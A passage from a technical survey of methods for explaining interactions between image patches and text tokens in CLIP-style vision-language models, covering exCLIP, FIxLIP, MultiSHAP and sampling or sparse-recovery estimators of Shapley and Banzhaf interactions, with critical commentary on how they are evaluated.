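Like the network that failed to learn XOR in the previous section, CLIP keeps its modalities separate until the last step. But it then combines them by multiplying instead of adding, so it can represent interactions. It can also have main effects, because a blank caption still has an embedding, and adding a patch to the image can move the image's embedding towards or away from it.

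The factorisation also simplifies the averages over contexts. Under the weighted Banzhaf index, every other player joins the context independently, so the patches in a context are independent of the tokens in it. The average dot product therefore equals the dot product of the average changes, and all 490 interactions can be computed from one average change per patch and one per token. SII doesn't allow this, because its contexts tend to be full in both modalities or empty in both.

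### exCLIP: gradients instead of coalitions

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, also end up with one vector per patch and one per token, but they get them from gradients. Their method, known as exCLIP, works as follows:

1. Take a black image and a string of padding tokens as the references.
2. Move from the black image to the real one in 50 equal steps. At each step, compute how sensitive the image embedding is to each patch.
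3. Average these sensitivities over the steps and multiply by how far each patch moved in total. This gives a vector for each patch.
4. Do the same for the caption to get a vector for each token.
5. Take the dot product of every patch vector with every token vector.

The patch vectors add up to the whole change in the image embedding, and the token vectors to the whole change in the text embedding. Apart from numerical error, the matrix therefore adds up to

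v(image, caption) − v(black image, caption) − v(image, padding) + v(black image, padding)

This is the interaction between the two whole modalities, divided among patch–token pairs. Moeller and colleagues assume that the three scores involving a reference are close to zero, in which case the matrix explains the entire similarity. In the dog example, this assumption would be badly wrong if the starting embeddings belonged to the blank inputs, because the matrix would total 0.16 while the similarity was 0.96.

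exCLIP needs access to the model's internals and works only if the two encoders are fully separate. In practice, Moeller and colleagues also start from the second-last layer of each encoder instead of the pixels and words, because going back to the inputs is very expensive. By that layer, each patch position already contains information from other patches, so a bright square on the map may partly reflect something elsewhere in the picture.

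Even so, the matrices locate objects well. In tests of OpenAI's CLIP on the COCO dataset, the patch that interacted most strongly with a word naming an object fell inside the human-drawn box around that object 79% of the time, compared with 55% for the best rival method. CLIP learns only from whole images paired with whole captions, so it must have learned to match words to regions by itself.

A second experiment used photographs with two different objects. Each object's word scored positively with its own region in 97.1% of cases, and negatively with the other object's region in 65.6%. Moeller and colleagues conclude that CLIP can penalise mismatches, though it doesn't always do so. About half of the failures they analysed involved scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms and baseball courts, where the model seems to have trouble telling the objects apart.

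*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) applies the matrices outside model auditing, using them to predict which parts of a picture people prefer to look at.

### FIxLIP: fitting a score for every token and pair

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, treat the encoders as a black box and fit a regression to masked inputs. Their method, FIxLIP, estimates the score of a coalition M as

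estimate(M) = e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

where the sums run over the players and pairs of players in M. It includes patch–patch and token–token pairs as well as patch–token pairs. The terms minimise the squared error over all coalitions, with each coalition weighted by

p^|M| · (1 − p)^(n − |M|)

This is the probability of getting M if each of the n players stays with probability p. At p = 0.5, all coalitions count equally, and FIxLIP is Faith-Banzhaf. At p = 0.7, a typical coalition keeps about 41 of the 59 players, so the fit depends less on nearly empty inputs, which were not in the model's training data. The fitted pair terms are the weighted Banzhaf interactions.

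A missing patch is set to zero after the image is normalised. A missing token stays in place, but the text encoder's attention mask hides it. The markers at the start and end of the caption are always present and aren't players.

The fit can also produce an ordinary heatmap, in which player i's value is eᵢ plus p times the sum of its pair terms. This is the player's weighted Banzhaf value in the fitted game.

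#### Pairing every masked image with every masked caption

A standard estimator draws a random coalition and runs both encoders to get one score. FIxLIP masks the image and the caption separately, encodes each masked input once, and then scores every masked image against every masked caption with a dot product. For example, 7,096 masked images and 296 masked captions require 7,392 encoder runs and give about 2.1 million scores. The dot products take very little compute compared with the encoder runs.

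These scores are not independent, since each masked image appears in 296 of them, so their number can overstate how much information the sample contains. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the estimated squared error is still unbiased and give bounds for its variance. The estimate is at best as precise as one from 2.1 million independent coalitions and at worst as precise as one from 284, which is the product of 7,096 and 296 divided by their sum.

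In measurements, the shortcut made the model runs over 20 times faster and the whole computation, which also includes drawing the masks and solving the regression, about 5 times faster. It works only when the model has separate encoders for images and text. If patches and words mix inside one network, as in most chatbots, every combination needs its own run.

Larger inputs are still a problem, since 196 patches and 30 tokens form 25,425 pairs, too many to fit comfortably. Baniecki and colleagues either keep only the 72 players with the largest individual values, which leaves 2,556 pairs, or fit only the 5,880 patch–token pairs. Keeping only 72 players could miss a patch that matters only through its interactions, if those interactions cancel out in its individual value.

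More efficient ways of fitting already exist. Thies and colleagues found that ProxySHAP explained CLIP better than FIxLIP's regression did with the same number of model calls, which they varied from 1,000 to 100,000. The version of ProxySHAP with an additional correction step took about ten times as long. They counted each call as running both encoders on one image–text pair, so their comparison doesn't account for the computation FIxLIP saves by pairing masks.

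### Deletion, insertion and the pointing game

To test FIxLIP, Baniecki and colleagues asked whether an explanation can identify which parts of the input produce high and low scores. For every size k, they searched for the sets of k players whose terms predict the highest and lowest similarity. They then ran the model on both sets and measured the area between the two curves. With a plain heatmap, the best set is always the k players with the highest values, so each best set contains the next smaller one, whereas pair terms allow a patch to enter the best set at one size and leave it at the next.

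FIxLIP did better than the heatmap methods and exCLIP on this test, averaged over 1,000 image–caption pairs from COCO. It also found players whose removal raised the similarity, which the gradient-based methods mostly missed. The setting p = 0.7 worked better until about half of the input was missing, and p = 0.3 worked better after that. The pairs were those with the highest similarity scores, so the test shows little about captions that don't match their images.

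In the pointing game, Baniecki and colleagues put four ImageNet photographs in a two-by-two grid and wrote a caption that names one to four of the objects. A good explanation should, for example, link the word "banana" positively to the banana's quarter and negatively, if at all, to the other three. The score is the share of the total absolute interaction that has the right sign for its word and quarter.

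| Method | 1 object named | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (gradient heatmap) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| FIxLIP with Shapley weights | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| exCLIP | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

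Baniecki and colleagues describe this as a sanity check that heatmaps fail, but the failure is largely due to the scoring. A single heatmap gives each patch the same score for every word. If all of these scores are positive, even a perfect heatmap scores at most 1 with one object, 0.50 with two, 0.33 with three and 0.25 with four. Grad-ECLIP is close to this ceiling from two objects onwards, and slightly exceeds it at four, which is possible because negative values can earn credit. The table therefore confirms that one heatmap can't show which patches match each of four words, but it doesn't show that the heatmap is wrong about the image as a whole.

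The stated random baseline of 0.25 also makes the pair-based methods look better than they should. An even, all-positive map would score 0.25, but a method that gave each pair a random sign would score about 0.50, because half of the pairs in every quarter would be right by chance. Scores of 0.81 to 0.92 are still well above 0.50.

exCLIP wins the pointing game and loses the deletion and insertion test for the same reason. It computes only patch–token interactions, and these are all that the pointing game counts. Predicting the score of a masked input also takes main effects and interactions within each modality. Suppose two patches both show the same dog, and either one is enough for the model to recognise it. Each patch interacts positively with "dog", and adding up the two interactions counts the same evidence twice. FIxLIP can correct this with a negative patch–patch term, while exCLIP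 has no such term.

Moeller and colleagues used a milder test, on which exCLIP does better. They left the caption intact and removed image patches in order of importance, so a good order should make the similarity fall quickly. For OpenAI's CLIP, the area under the curve was 16.3 with exCLIP's order, 20.3 with the best rival's and 20.5 with a random order. It is reasonable to use exCLIP to find which region goes with which word, but predicting what the model will do with parts of the input missing requires FIxLIP or something like it.

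Pointing scores are harder to compare across models. With two objects named, FIxLIP scored 0.90 on SigLIP-2, a more recent encoder, and 0.81 on a CLIP model of similar size. Baniecki and colleagues take this to mean that interactions explain SigLIP-2 more faithfully. But the game measures faithfulness only if the model itself links each word to the right quarter. If CLIP confuses the objects more often, even a perfectly accurate explanation of it would score lower.

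An accurate explanation can look wrong. In one of their examples, the strongest interaction was between the text token "doll" and an image patch with the printed word "dollar". The model had matched the spelling, and an explanation that pointed to a doll would have hidden this.

A heatmap can also be made word-specific without a full table of pairs. In the metagame paper discussed earlier, Baniecki and colleagues recompute a Grad-ECLIP heatmap with different subsets of the caption's tokens present, then use Shapley values to measure how much each token changes it. One example applies this to the tokens "hydr" and "ant", which make up "hydrant", and to "black" and "dog". The result has a direction, because it measures how a word changes the importance of an image region. Any faults in the underlying heatmap method also affect the result.

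### MultiSHAP and its synergy ratio

*MultiSHAP* reports a matrix with one row per patch and one column per token, where each entry estimates the pair's SII. It needs only the model's scores on masked inputs, so it also works for models that mix patches and tokens. For question answering, the score is the logit of one answer, and for image–text retrieval it is the cosine similarity.

The matrix then becomes a single number, the synergy ratio:

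R = sum of the positive entries / sum of the absolute values of all entries

A ratio above 0.5 counts as synergistic and one below 0.5 as suppressive. The paper describes four patterns, each illustrated by one of the cases below. The medical cases concern Cornelia de Lange syndrome, a genetic condition with distinctive facial features.

| | Mostly positive interactions | Mostly negative interactions |
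|---|---|---|
| Right answer | syndrome recognised (0.54) | "Are both dogs white?" answered No (0.41) |
| Wrong answer | wrong colour given for a bottle top (0.62) | syndrome mistaken for another (0.46) |

In the dog example, *MultiSHAP* interprets the negative interactions around the white dog as filtering out misleading evidence. In the bottle-top example, it attributes the error to positive interactions with colourful objects lower in the refrigerator. Both readings are plausible, but the ratio doesn't establish them. Every prediction is right or wrong and has a ratio above or below 0.5, so any reasonably large dataset will contain all four combinations. Masking the white dog and checking whether the answer changes would test the first reading directly.

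#### What the algorithm estimates

The paper's text describes sampling stratified by coalition size, but the printed algorithm draws coalitions uniformly at random. For each coalition, the algorithm computes the discrete derivative of every patch–token pair absent from it, then averages the derivatives for each pair. Uniform sampling makes all coalitions that lack a given pair equally likely, so the average estimates the Banzhaf interaction index rather than the Shapley interaction index (SII).

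For example, with two patches and two tokens, each pair has four possible contexts. Sampling them uniformly picks the context with both other inputs a quarter of the time, so the pair gets the Banzhaf share of 1/4 of the four-way coefficient. Picking the context's size first, with sizes 0, 1 and 2 equally likely, selects that same context a third of the time, which gives the SII share of 1/3.

The gap between SII and Banzhaf grows with the number of members in the interaction. For a ten-member set, such as nine patches of one object and its name, SII gives each pair in the set 1/9 of the set's coefficient, while Banzhaf gives it 1/256.

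Drawing coalition sizes evenly doesn't quite fix this if the same coalition is used for every pair absent from it. Small coalitions leave more pairs absent, so they enter the averages more often. The average context would then be a quarter full instead of half full, and the result would match neither index. A correct version draws the context separately for each pair or reweights the results.

A smaller problem is that the printed formula for SII includes a factor of one half that the sampling formula doesn't. This doesn't affect the synergy ratio, because constant factors cancel.

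#### What noise does to the ratio

Suppose a model has no patch–token interactions, so every entry in the matrix is sampling error. Errors are about equally likely to be positive or negative, so the ratio will be close to 0.5. With 490 independent, normally distributed errors, about 95% of inputs would have a ratio between 0.44 and 0.56. The errors in MultiSHAP aren't independent, because pairs share the same coalitions, so the range is probably wider.

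Many of the reported values are in this region:

| Dataset | Mean synergy ratio | Share of inputs above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (questions about photographs) | 0.515 | 0.529 |
| GestaltMatcher (rare diseases) | 0.517 | 0.531 |
| COCO (captions) | 0.558 | 0.508 |
| Flickr30K (captions) | 0.537 | 0.563 |

Five hundred coin tosses, one for each input, would give a share of heads between 0.456 and 0.544 about 95% of the time. Three of the four datasets fall inside that range. The mean ratios may still reflect a slight excess of positive interactions, since they are averages over many inputs. But without an error estimate, it seems unjustified to call a single input with a ratio of 0.54 synergistic.

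Noise also pulls large ratios towards 0.5. If 20 pairs have a true interaction of +1 and the entries for another 470 are errors with an average size of 0.1, half of them positive, the ratio is (20 + 23.5) / (20 + 47) = 0.65, even though every real interaction is positive. With 128 uniformly drawn coalitions, both members of a given pair are absent from only about 32, so the entries may well be noisy.

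The ratio also doesn't measure how strong the interactions are, since doubling every entry in a matrix leaves its ratio unchanged. *MultiSHAP* reports mean ratios of 0.61, 0.59 and 0.54 for three genetic syndromes, in order of how distinctive the patients' faces are, and concludes that interactions contribute more where faces are more informative. That comparison should use the total absolute interaction instead, ideally after subtracting what noise alone would produce.

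A simple control would be to compute the ratio for images paired with unrelated captions, or for a model that is additive by design. Repeating the estimate with new coalitions would show which entries are stable.

For a more demanding control, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026), in *GridVQA-X*, trained two models with the same architecture on pictures of coloured shapes, with questions such as how many red squares are to the left of a blue circle. In one model's training data, red squares also appeared in the wrong places, so the model had to learn the spatial relation. In the other's, every red square was in the right place, so counting red squares was enough. A faithful explanation should show that "left of" and the blue circle matter only to the model that learned the relation. Widely used explanation methods failed to distinguish the two models. Both models match words with shapes,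 so an interaction between image and text is not in itself evidence of spatial reasoning.

### Grouping word fragments into medical phrases

Splitting text into tokens can make an explanation unreadable. The tokeniser breaks *CT angiogram with saddle embolus*, a caption for a scan of a blood clot, into fragments such as "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". In *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing*, Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues (2026) combine such fragments before applying FIxLIP to BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for biomedical images. Their method, ParseFIxLIP, uses a grammar parser to find words that belong together, then masks or restores each group as one player.

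Rymarski and colleagues compared the original tokens with whole words, noun phrases, and groups built from a word and its modifiers. On 128 short captions, noun phrases and modifier groups gave the best fit, with a median rank correlation of nearly 0.9 between estimated and actual scores. The area between the insertion and deletion curves averaged 0.79 for modifier groups and 0.73 for the original tokens, but it varied so much between captions that this difference may not mean much. On captions of more than 30 words, the original tokens did slightly better. Rymarski and colleagues suggest that the original tokens capture the model's scattered attention to minor words, which grouping smooths out.

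Their strongest claim concerns adjusted R², which penalises an explanation for having many terms. On long captions, ordinary R² was similar for all methods, but adjusted R² was much lower for the original tokens, and negative for two captions. This gap is puzzling because they used 50,000 masked inputs, and 70 players have 2,485 main effects and pairs. With those numbers, the adjustment would lower an R² of 0.70 only to 0.68. The gap would be large only if the calculation used far fewer inputs.

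The fits also describe different games. Grouping rules out inputs in which half of "saddle" is missing, and these may be the hardest to predict. R² can therefore be higher after grouping because the remaining inputs are easier to predict. Grouping also hides interactions between words in a phrase, such as whether "left" changes the meaning of "kidney".

For clinicians, that is often a good tradeoff. A radiologist can check a link between "the right kidney" and a region of the scan, but a link between "embol" and the same region isn't much use. However, the parser makes mistakes. In one caption it separated "breast" from "nodule", which left it unclear how the model treated the finding.

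The examples also suggest that BiomedCLIP relies on marks added to the images. The word "arrow" interacted strongly with a red arrow on a spine scan, and in the breast image an arrow mattered more for "nodule" than the nodule did. When Rymarski and colleagues turned one scan upside down, the similarity fell from 0.46 to 0.31 and the interactions shifted towards printed numbers and symbols. These individual cases show that the shortcut exists but not how common it is.

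### Separate experts for synergy and redundancy

A negative interaction can mean that a patch and a word carry the same information, or that they work against each other. Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish these cases in *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, partly by changing the model. Their model, FL-I²MoE, is a mixture of experts, which combines the predictions of several smaller networks using learned weights. Training encourages one expert per modality to use information found only in that modality, another to use information that both modalities contain, and another to use information that emerges from combining them.

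They then look for important pairs inside the relevant experts. For the synergy expert, they rank patch–token pairs by an estimate of SII. For the redundancy expert, they use a new score. In a given context, let a and b be the gains from adding each feature alone, and c the gain from adding both. The score has two parts:

base = max(0, min(c, max(a, b)))
span = |c − max(a, b)|

The redundancy score is the average base divided by 1 plus the average span. It is meant to be high when either feature alone would do and adding the second changes nothing. Simple cases show how it behaves:

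| Case | a | b | c | Discrete derivative | Redundancy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| The features cancel out | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Both features are needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| One feature does nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The score separates repetition from conflict, which the sign of SII can't do. But it gives the maximum score to a pair in which one feature is useless, because the formula uses only the larger of the two gains. A strong patch would therefore count as redundant with every irrelevant word in the text. Replacing max(a, b) with min(a, b) in the base would fix this case, since the useless feature's gain of 0 would make the score 0.

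Kim and colleagues checked their rankings by removing pairs from the model's input. They started from the 10% of features that each expert relied on most, then masked 5% of the possible pairs, chosen either at random or by interaction score.

| Dataset | Nothing masked | Random pairs | Top synergy pairs | Random pairs | Top redundancy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-IMDb (film genres) | 67.9 | 57.0 | 56.0 | 61.4 | 59.3 |
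| ENRICO (app screens) | 54.8 | 51.4 | 48.0 | 52.4 | 51.7 |
| MMHS150K (hate speech) | 70.0 | 68.0 | 67.1 | 68.4 | 67.5 |

The scores are micro-F1 for the film dataset and accuracy for the other two. The two experts start from different features, so each random column is the comparison for the column to its right.

Masking the top-ranked pairs always did more damage, but the additional loss was about two points or less, except for synergy on ENRICO. The scores are based on only four random contexts per pair and one trained model per dataset, so some of these differences could be noise. The additional damage also need not come from interactions. Kim and colleagues argue that it must, since all the candidates were important features, but features within the top 10% still differ in importance, and two sets with the same number of pairs can contain different numbers of distinct features.

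Removing both members of a pair is also a weak test of redundancy, because removing any two useful features would cause a loss. If a patch and a word are substitutes, masking either one alone should have little effect, and masking both should have a large one. Measuring all three losses for each pair would test this directly and also identify pairs in which one feature has no effect.

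## Estimating interactions when there are too many coalitions

With ten modalities, a full table of coalition scores takes 1,024 model calls per input, which is feasible for most models. An image of 196 patches with a 30-token caption has 226 players and 2^226 coalitions, about 10^68. There are only 25,425 pairs of players, but each pair's interaction index averages over more contexts than any computer could evaluate. Every index for an input this large therefore comes from a sample of coalitions and some assumption about the rest.

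### Hardness results and tractable models

Better algorithms can't remove this problem for models in general. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (2026) proves that, for two simple kinds of game, computing exact Shapley values is as hard as counting solutions. In the first, the knapsack game, a coalition scores 1 if it includes one designated player and the others' total weight stays within a limit. The second comes from logical formulas with ANDs and ORs but no NOTs. A fast method for computing the Shapley values of knapsack games could also be used to count the sets that fit in the knapsack, and most complexity theorists believe no fast method for that exists.

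*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) shows that computing Shapley values with marginal replacement is also NP-hard for a standard type of recurrent neural network, even if the inputs are independent. The proof uses efficiency, which implies that if the network outputs 0 or 1, its Shapley values add up to its output on the actual input minus the share of all inputs on which it outputs 1. A fast way to compute the values would therefore let us tell whether the network ever outputs 1, which is already NP-hard to decide.

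Computing interactions is at least as hard as computing single-player Shapley values. Any game can be extended with a player z such that the score is zero without z and unchanged with z. The discrete derivative of i and z is then i's marginal contribution in the original game, and the SII of the pair equals i's original Shapley value. A fast method for computing pairwise SII would therefore also compute Shapley values quickly.

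Some models have enough structure for exact computation. Decision trees are the most useful case, because each leaf is a simple game. Suppose a coalition reaches a leaf worth 0.4 when a certain patch is present and a certain word is absent. That leaf's only nonzero Möbius coefficients are 0.4 for the patch and −0.4 for the pair. Thies and colleagues add up these coefficients over all leaves. Computing each interaction this way takes time proportional to the size of the tree. Two features that never appear on the same path from root to leaf have an interaction of exactly zero.

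*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) covers models built by multiplying small arrays together. These models are linear in each input separately, so one can feed in "present minus absent" for all k players in a set at once. A single evaluation then gives their discrete derivative, which would otherwise require 2^k scores.

Vision–language transformers belong to neither class. The hardness results concern exact answers in the worst case, though, and leave room for good estimates.

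### Sampling orderings and contexts

The oldest approach samples random orders in which the players arrive. For SII, each order gives information only about pairs of players that arrive consecutively. With 226 players, one order takes about 450 model calls and updates 225 pairs, so updating each pair once on average takes roughly 51,000 calls. A reliable average needs far more than one update per pair.

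Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, rearranged the definition so that every call updates every interaction. They write an index as a weighted sum over all coalitions, in which a coalition's weight depends only on its size and on how many members of the set it contains. For the Banzhaf interaction of a pair, the result is especially simple:

interaction = 4 · average of (±v)

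where the average runs over random coalitions. The sign is plus if both players are present or both are absent, and minus if only one is present.

This estimator is unbiased and requires no assumptions about the model. Its error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of model calls. When the budget allows, SHAP-IQ also evaluates all the very small and very large coalitions and samples only from the sizes in between.

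The drawback is that the estimator averages whole scores, whereas the definition uses differences between scores. Suppose nearly every coalition scores 0.8 above the empty one and a pair doesn't interact at all. Each call then contributes either +3.2 or −3.2. These values cancel in the long run, but after 10,000 calls the standard error is still 0.032, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 100,000 calls. With too few calls, the results table will be full of moderate interactions that change sign from one run to the next.

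*SVARM-IQ* (2024) reduces this noise by stratifying the sampled coalitions by size and by which members of the set they contain. It averages the scores within each group, then combines the averages. In the example, every group average would be 0.8, so the estimate would be exactly zero once each group had a sample. The method can compute several indices from the same averages without further model calls.

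Larger sets need far more samples. Thies and colleagues bound the variance of the SHAP-IQ type of estimator when coalition sizes are equally likely. For SII of a set of s players, with s at least 2, the bound is proportional to

(largest score)² · n^(s − 1) / number of calls

With 226 players, the bound for triples is 226 times the bound for pairs.

Most of these methods are available in shapiq, an open-source Python package that Fumagalli and colleagues introduced with SHAP-IQ. The package also contains benchmark games with exact answers, so users can test an estimator on them before applying it to a real model.

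### Weighted regression and balanced designs

Because Faith-Shap is defined as a regression, it can be estimated by fitting the same regression to sampled coalitions. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) extends this approach to SII, which requires a separate weighted regression for each order. It also describes a variant that needs less computation and uses a single regression, but that variant doesn't converge to SII no matter how many coalitions are sampled.

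A regression needs more data than unknowns. At order two, 226 players have 25,652 terms, counting the constant. With fewer model calls than terms, infinitely many sets of terms fit the sampled scores exactly, and most of them predict new coalitions badly. Even with enough calls, the regression requires a matrix of 25,652 by 25,652 entries, which takes up about 5 gigabytes. Adding a penalty can favour explanations with few nonzero terms, but the result then depends on the assumption that few terms matter.

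The second danger is contamination. A fit that stops at pairs has to absorb the effects of larger sets into its existing terms, and an unlucky sample of masks may put them in the wrong ones. *CUBE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) borrows a remedy from the design of agricultural and industrial experiments. Each player is present in half of the masks, and every pair of players appears equally often in each of its four combinations of present and absent. The design also includes the opposite of every mask.

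Pairing each mask with its opposite removes main effects from the pair estimates. If two players match in a mask (both kept or both masked), they also match in its opposite, and if they differ in one, they differ in the other, so the two scores enter the estimate with the same sign. For an additive model, the two scores always add up to the same total, and these totals cancel across the balanced design. All components of odd order cancel for the same reason, however large they are.

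With 226 players, the smallest such design estimates all 25,425 pairwise interactions from 512 masks, including repeats. That is too few to measure every interaction separately, and Kim and colleagues give the exact probability that two effects become inseparable. For two pairs with no player in common, that probability is 1 in 253. Each pair shares no player with 24,976 others, so its estimate also includes the interactions of about 99 of them, with random signs. The random signs make the estimate correct on average over many designs, but the estimate from a single design may be far off. If most interactions are tiny, the estimates may still be good enough to find the few strong ones.

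On tabular models, this method generally beat several sampling-based estimators. At the largest budgets tested, an order-two regression had the lowest average error, so the balanced design seems most useful when few model calls are available.

### Sparse Möbius recovery, step by step

If only a few Möbius coefficients matter, an estimator can look for only those. The method in *Learning to Understand* by Kang and colleagues does this without listing all the candidates. Suppose there are two patches, P and Q, and two words, A and B. The only nonzero coefficients, unknown to the analyst, are 0.30 for P, 0.10 for B, 0.20 for the pair PB and 0.40 for the pair QA.

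Subsampling keeps the words A and B present and scores the four combinations of P and Q. The scores are 0.10 with neither, 0.60 with P, 0.50 with Q and 1.00 with both. It then applies the fast Möbius transform to these four scores, and repeats the process with P and Q always present and the words varying.

**Collisions.** Each result is the sum of all coefficients that have the same members among the varied players:

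| Varied players | Members among them | Coefficients collected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | none | B | 0.10 |
| | P | P and PB | 0.50 |
| | Q | QA | 0.40 |
| | P and Q | none | 0 |
| A and B | none | P | 0.30 |
| | A | QA | 0.40 |
| | B | B and PB | 0.30 |
| | A and B | none | 0 |

In the identification step, the analyst sees only the last column and must work out which results contain a single coefficient. To do this, the analyst repeats each group of runs with one more player removed. A result with one coefficient drops to zero if the removed player is in that coefficient's set and stays the same if it isn't. The 0.40 for Q drops to zero without A and stays at 0.40 without B, so it belongs to QA. The 0.50 for P falls to 0.30 without B, so at least two coefficients have collided.

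**Peeling.** In the second group, P appears alone, with a coefficient of 0.30. Subtracting this from the 0.50 in the first group leaves 0.20, which now passes the test for a single coefficient and belongs to PB. PB never appeared alone in either group, so only subtraction could reveal it. Each coefficient found this way may isolate others, so the process continues until nothing is left to subtract.

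This method saves few calls for small inputs. Kang and colleagues need 56 of the 64 possible calls in an example based on the six-word film review, reduced to its four largest coefficients. The method saves more for larger inputs, because the number of calls grows only in proportion to K · n for K nonzero coefficients among n players. In simulations with 1,000 players and 100 coefficients, it recovered the coefficients perfectly with roughly 100,000 calls.

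If no interaction has more than t members, the number of calls grows only with K · t · log n. The method needs fewer calls because it uses group testing, which was developed in the 1940s to screen soldiers for syphilis by pooling their blood samples. To identify a set, it removes many players at once and narrows down the members from the pattern of results, rather than removing players one at a time.

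The evidence for sparsity is the earlier finding that a few thousand coefficients were enough for three models with about 20 inputs each. Low-order coefficients contributed the most. None of these models used images, and the same exhaustive check is infeasible with 226 players.

The guarantees also assume that the important coefficients are scattered at random. Real coefficients cluster, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge, because words that interact in pairs tend to appear together in triples as well. Clustered coefficients collide more often, leaving results that peeling cannot resolve.

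### Why overlapping AND terms are hard to separate

Compressed sensing, the standard tool for finding a few large unknowns from a small number of random measurements, is poorly suited to Möbius coefficients because it requires the unknowns to have clearly different effects on the measurements. A Möbius coefficient works like a logical AND, contributing only when every player in its set is present, so the effects of nested sets overlap heavily. For example, a set of nine players and the same set plus a tenth can be told apart only in runs where the first nine are all present and the tenth is missing.

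*Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2026) shows that random masks can't solve this. If each player is present with probability p, the overlap between the two traces, measured as the cosine of the angle between them, is about √p. The usual guarantees need an overlap below about 0.41, which rules out p = 0.5 (0.71) but allows p = 0.16 (0.40). But at p = 0.16, only about one run in 17 million distinguishes the two sets. Raising p enough to make such runs common makes the traces nearly identical.

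Adaptive methods avoid the trade-off by choosing each mask based on earlier scores. In the four-player example, the full score is 1.00. Removing P lowers it to 0.50, so the coefficients that involve P add up to 0.50, and the rest also add up to 0.50. Removing both P and Q lowers the score to 0.10, so the coefficients that involve Q but not P add up to 0.40. The algorithm keeps splitting the groups, drops any group whose sum is zero, and stops when each remaining group contains a single coefficient.

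Erginbas and colleagues give two versions, neither of which assumes that the coefficients are scattered at random. For K coefficients that each involve at most t players, the fully adaptive version needs a number of calls proportional to K · t · log(n/t). They prove that no deterministic method can improve on this by more than a factor of about log K in the worst case. The partially adaptive version needs about t times as many calls but can run them in large batches. The number of batches doesn't depend on K, which matters when many processors are available.

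Erginbas and colleagues tested the fully adaptive version on networks of chemical reactions and digital circuits, with up to 3,719 players. Most coefficients in these systems are exactly zero, whereas in a neural network nearly every group of players has a small nonzero coefficient, so few can be dropped. They list robustness to noise as an open problem.

For multimodal models, the assumption that coefficients never cancel is at least as worrying. The earlier classifier that needs only one of two inputs has coefficients of 1 for the image, 1 for the text and −1 for the pair. Removing the text doesn't change the score, so the coefficients that involve the text add up to zero and the algorithm drops them all. It would then attribute the whole score to the image, or to the text if it tested the image first. Redundancy between image and text is common, so this could happen often.

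### Sparse Fourier recovery

The Fourier transform of a game describes each score using parities, which record whether an odd or even number of a set's members are present. When random masks keep each player with probability one half, the parities of different sets are uncorrelated, so the overlap problem disappears. However, one AND term of t players spreads over 2^t Fourier coefficients, or 32 for a five-player interaction and 1,024 for a ten-player one. A model that is sparse in AND terms may be dense in Fourier coefficients, and vice versa.

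In *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues recover the large Fourier coefficients with the same cycle of subsampling, collision and peeling, but they identify each set with an error-correcting code. They treat the unknown set as a message and the noise in the scores as transmission errors, so the code can tolerate some wrong readings. At their settings, it handles sets of up to about five players, and 226 players would take roughly 30,000 calls. The method works for inputs with around 1,000 players. On long texts, it reproduced the model's outputs up to 20% more faithfully than explanations with main effects only.

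Tens of thousands of calls to a large model still take a lot of compute. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number about tenfold by assuming a hierarchy in which important large sets have important subsets. They checked this on 20 inputs from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. For the sets with the strongest coefficients, on average more than 80% of the subsets formed by removing one member were also among the strongest.

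That figure is less informative about the model than it looks, because the hierarchy is partly a property of the Fourier description. A single AND of three players has Fourier coefficients of equal size on all eight subsets, so it looks perfectly hierarchical even though it has no smaller interactions in the Möbius sense. The hierarchy still helps the search, which is what ProxySPEX needs it for.

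The algorithm fits boosted decision trees, which are sums of many small trees, to the model's scores on randomly masked inputs. It then extracts the trees' Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. One test used CLIP on captioned photographs, with 60 to 85 patches and words per input. About 200 coefficients matched the faithfulness of the full set, and the whole computation ran about five times faster than SPEX. With few model evaluations, SPEX often did no better than a fit with only main effects, so when sparse recovery fails, a model may appear to have no interactions.

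### Trees as stand-ins, with a correction

A fitted tree model is only a stand-in, and its interactions may differ from those of the real model. The ProxySHAP method by Thies and colleagues uses the linearity of the indices to separate the two:

index of the model = index of the trees + index of the leftover

The leftover is the model's score minus the trees' prediction for each coalition. The leaf-by-leaf formula computes the trees' interaction exactly, and SHAP-IQ's sampling formula estimates the leftover's interaction from the same model calls. In the earlier example with scores of 0.8, 10,000 calls gave a standard error of 0.032. If the trees predict each score to within about 0.05, the same calls give an error of about 0.002, because the sampling formula averages only the leftovers.

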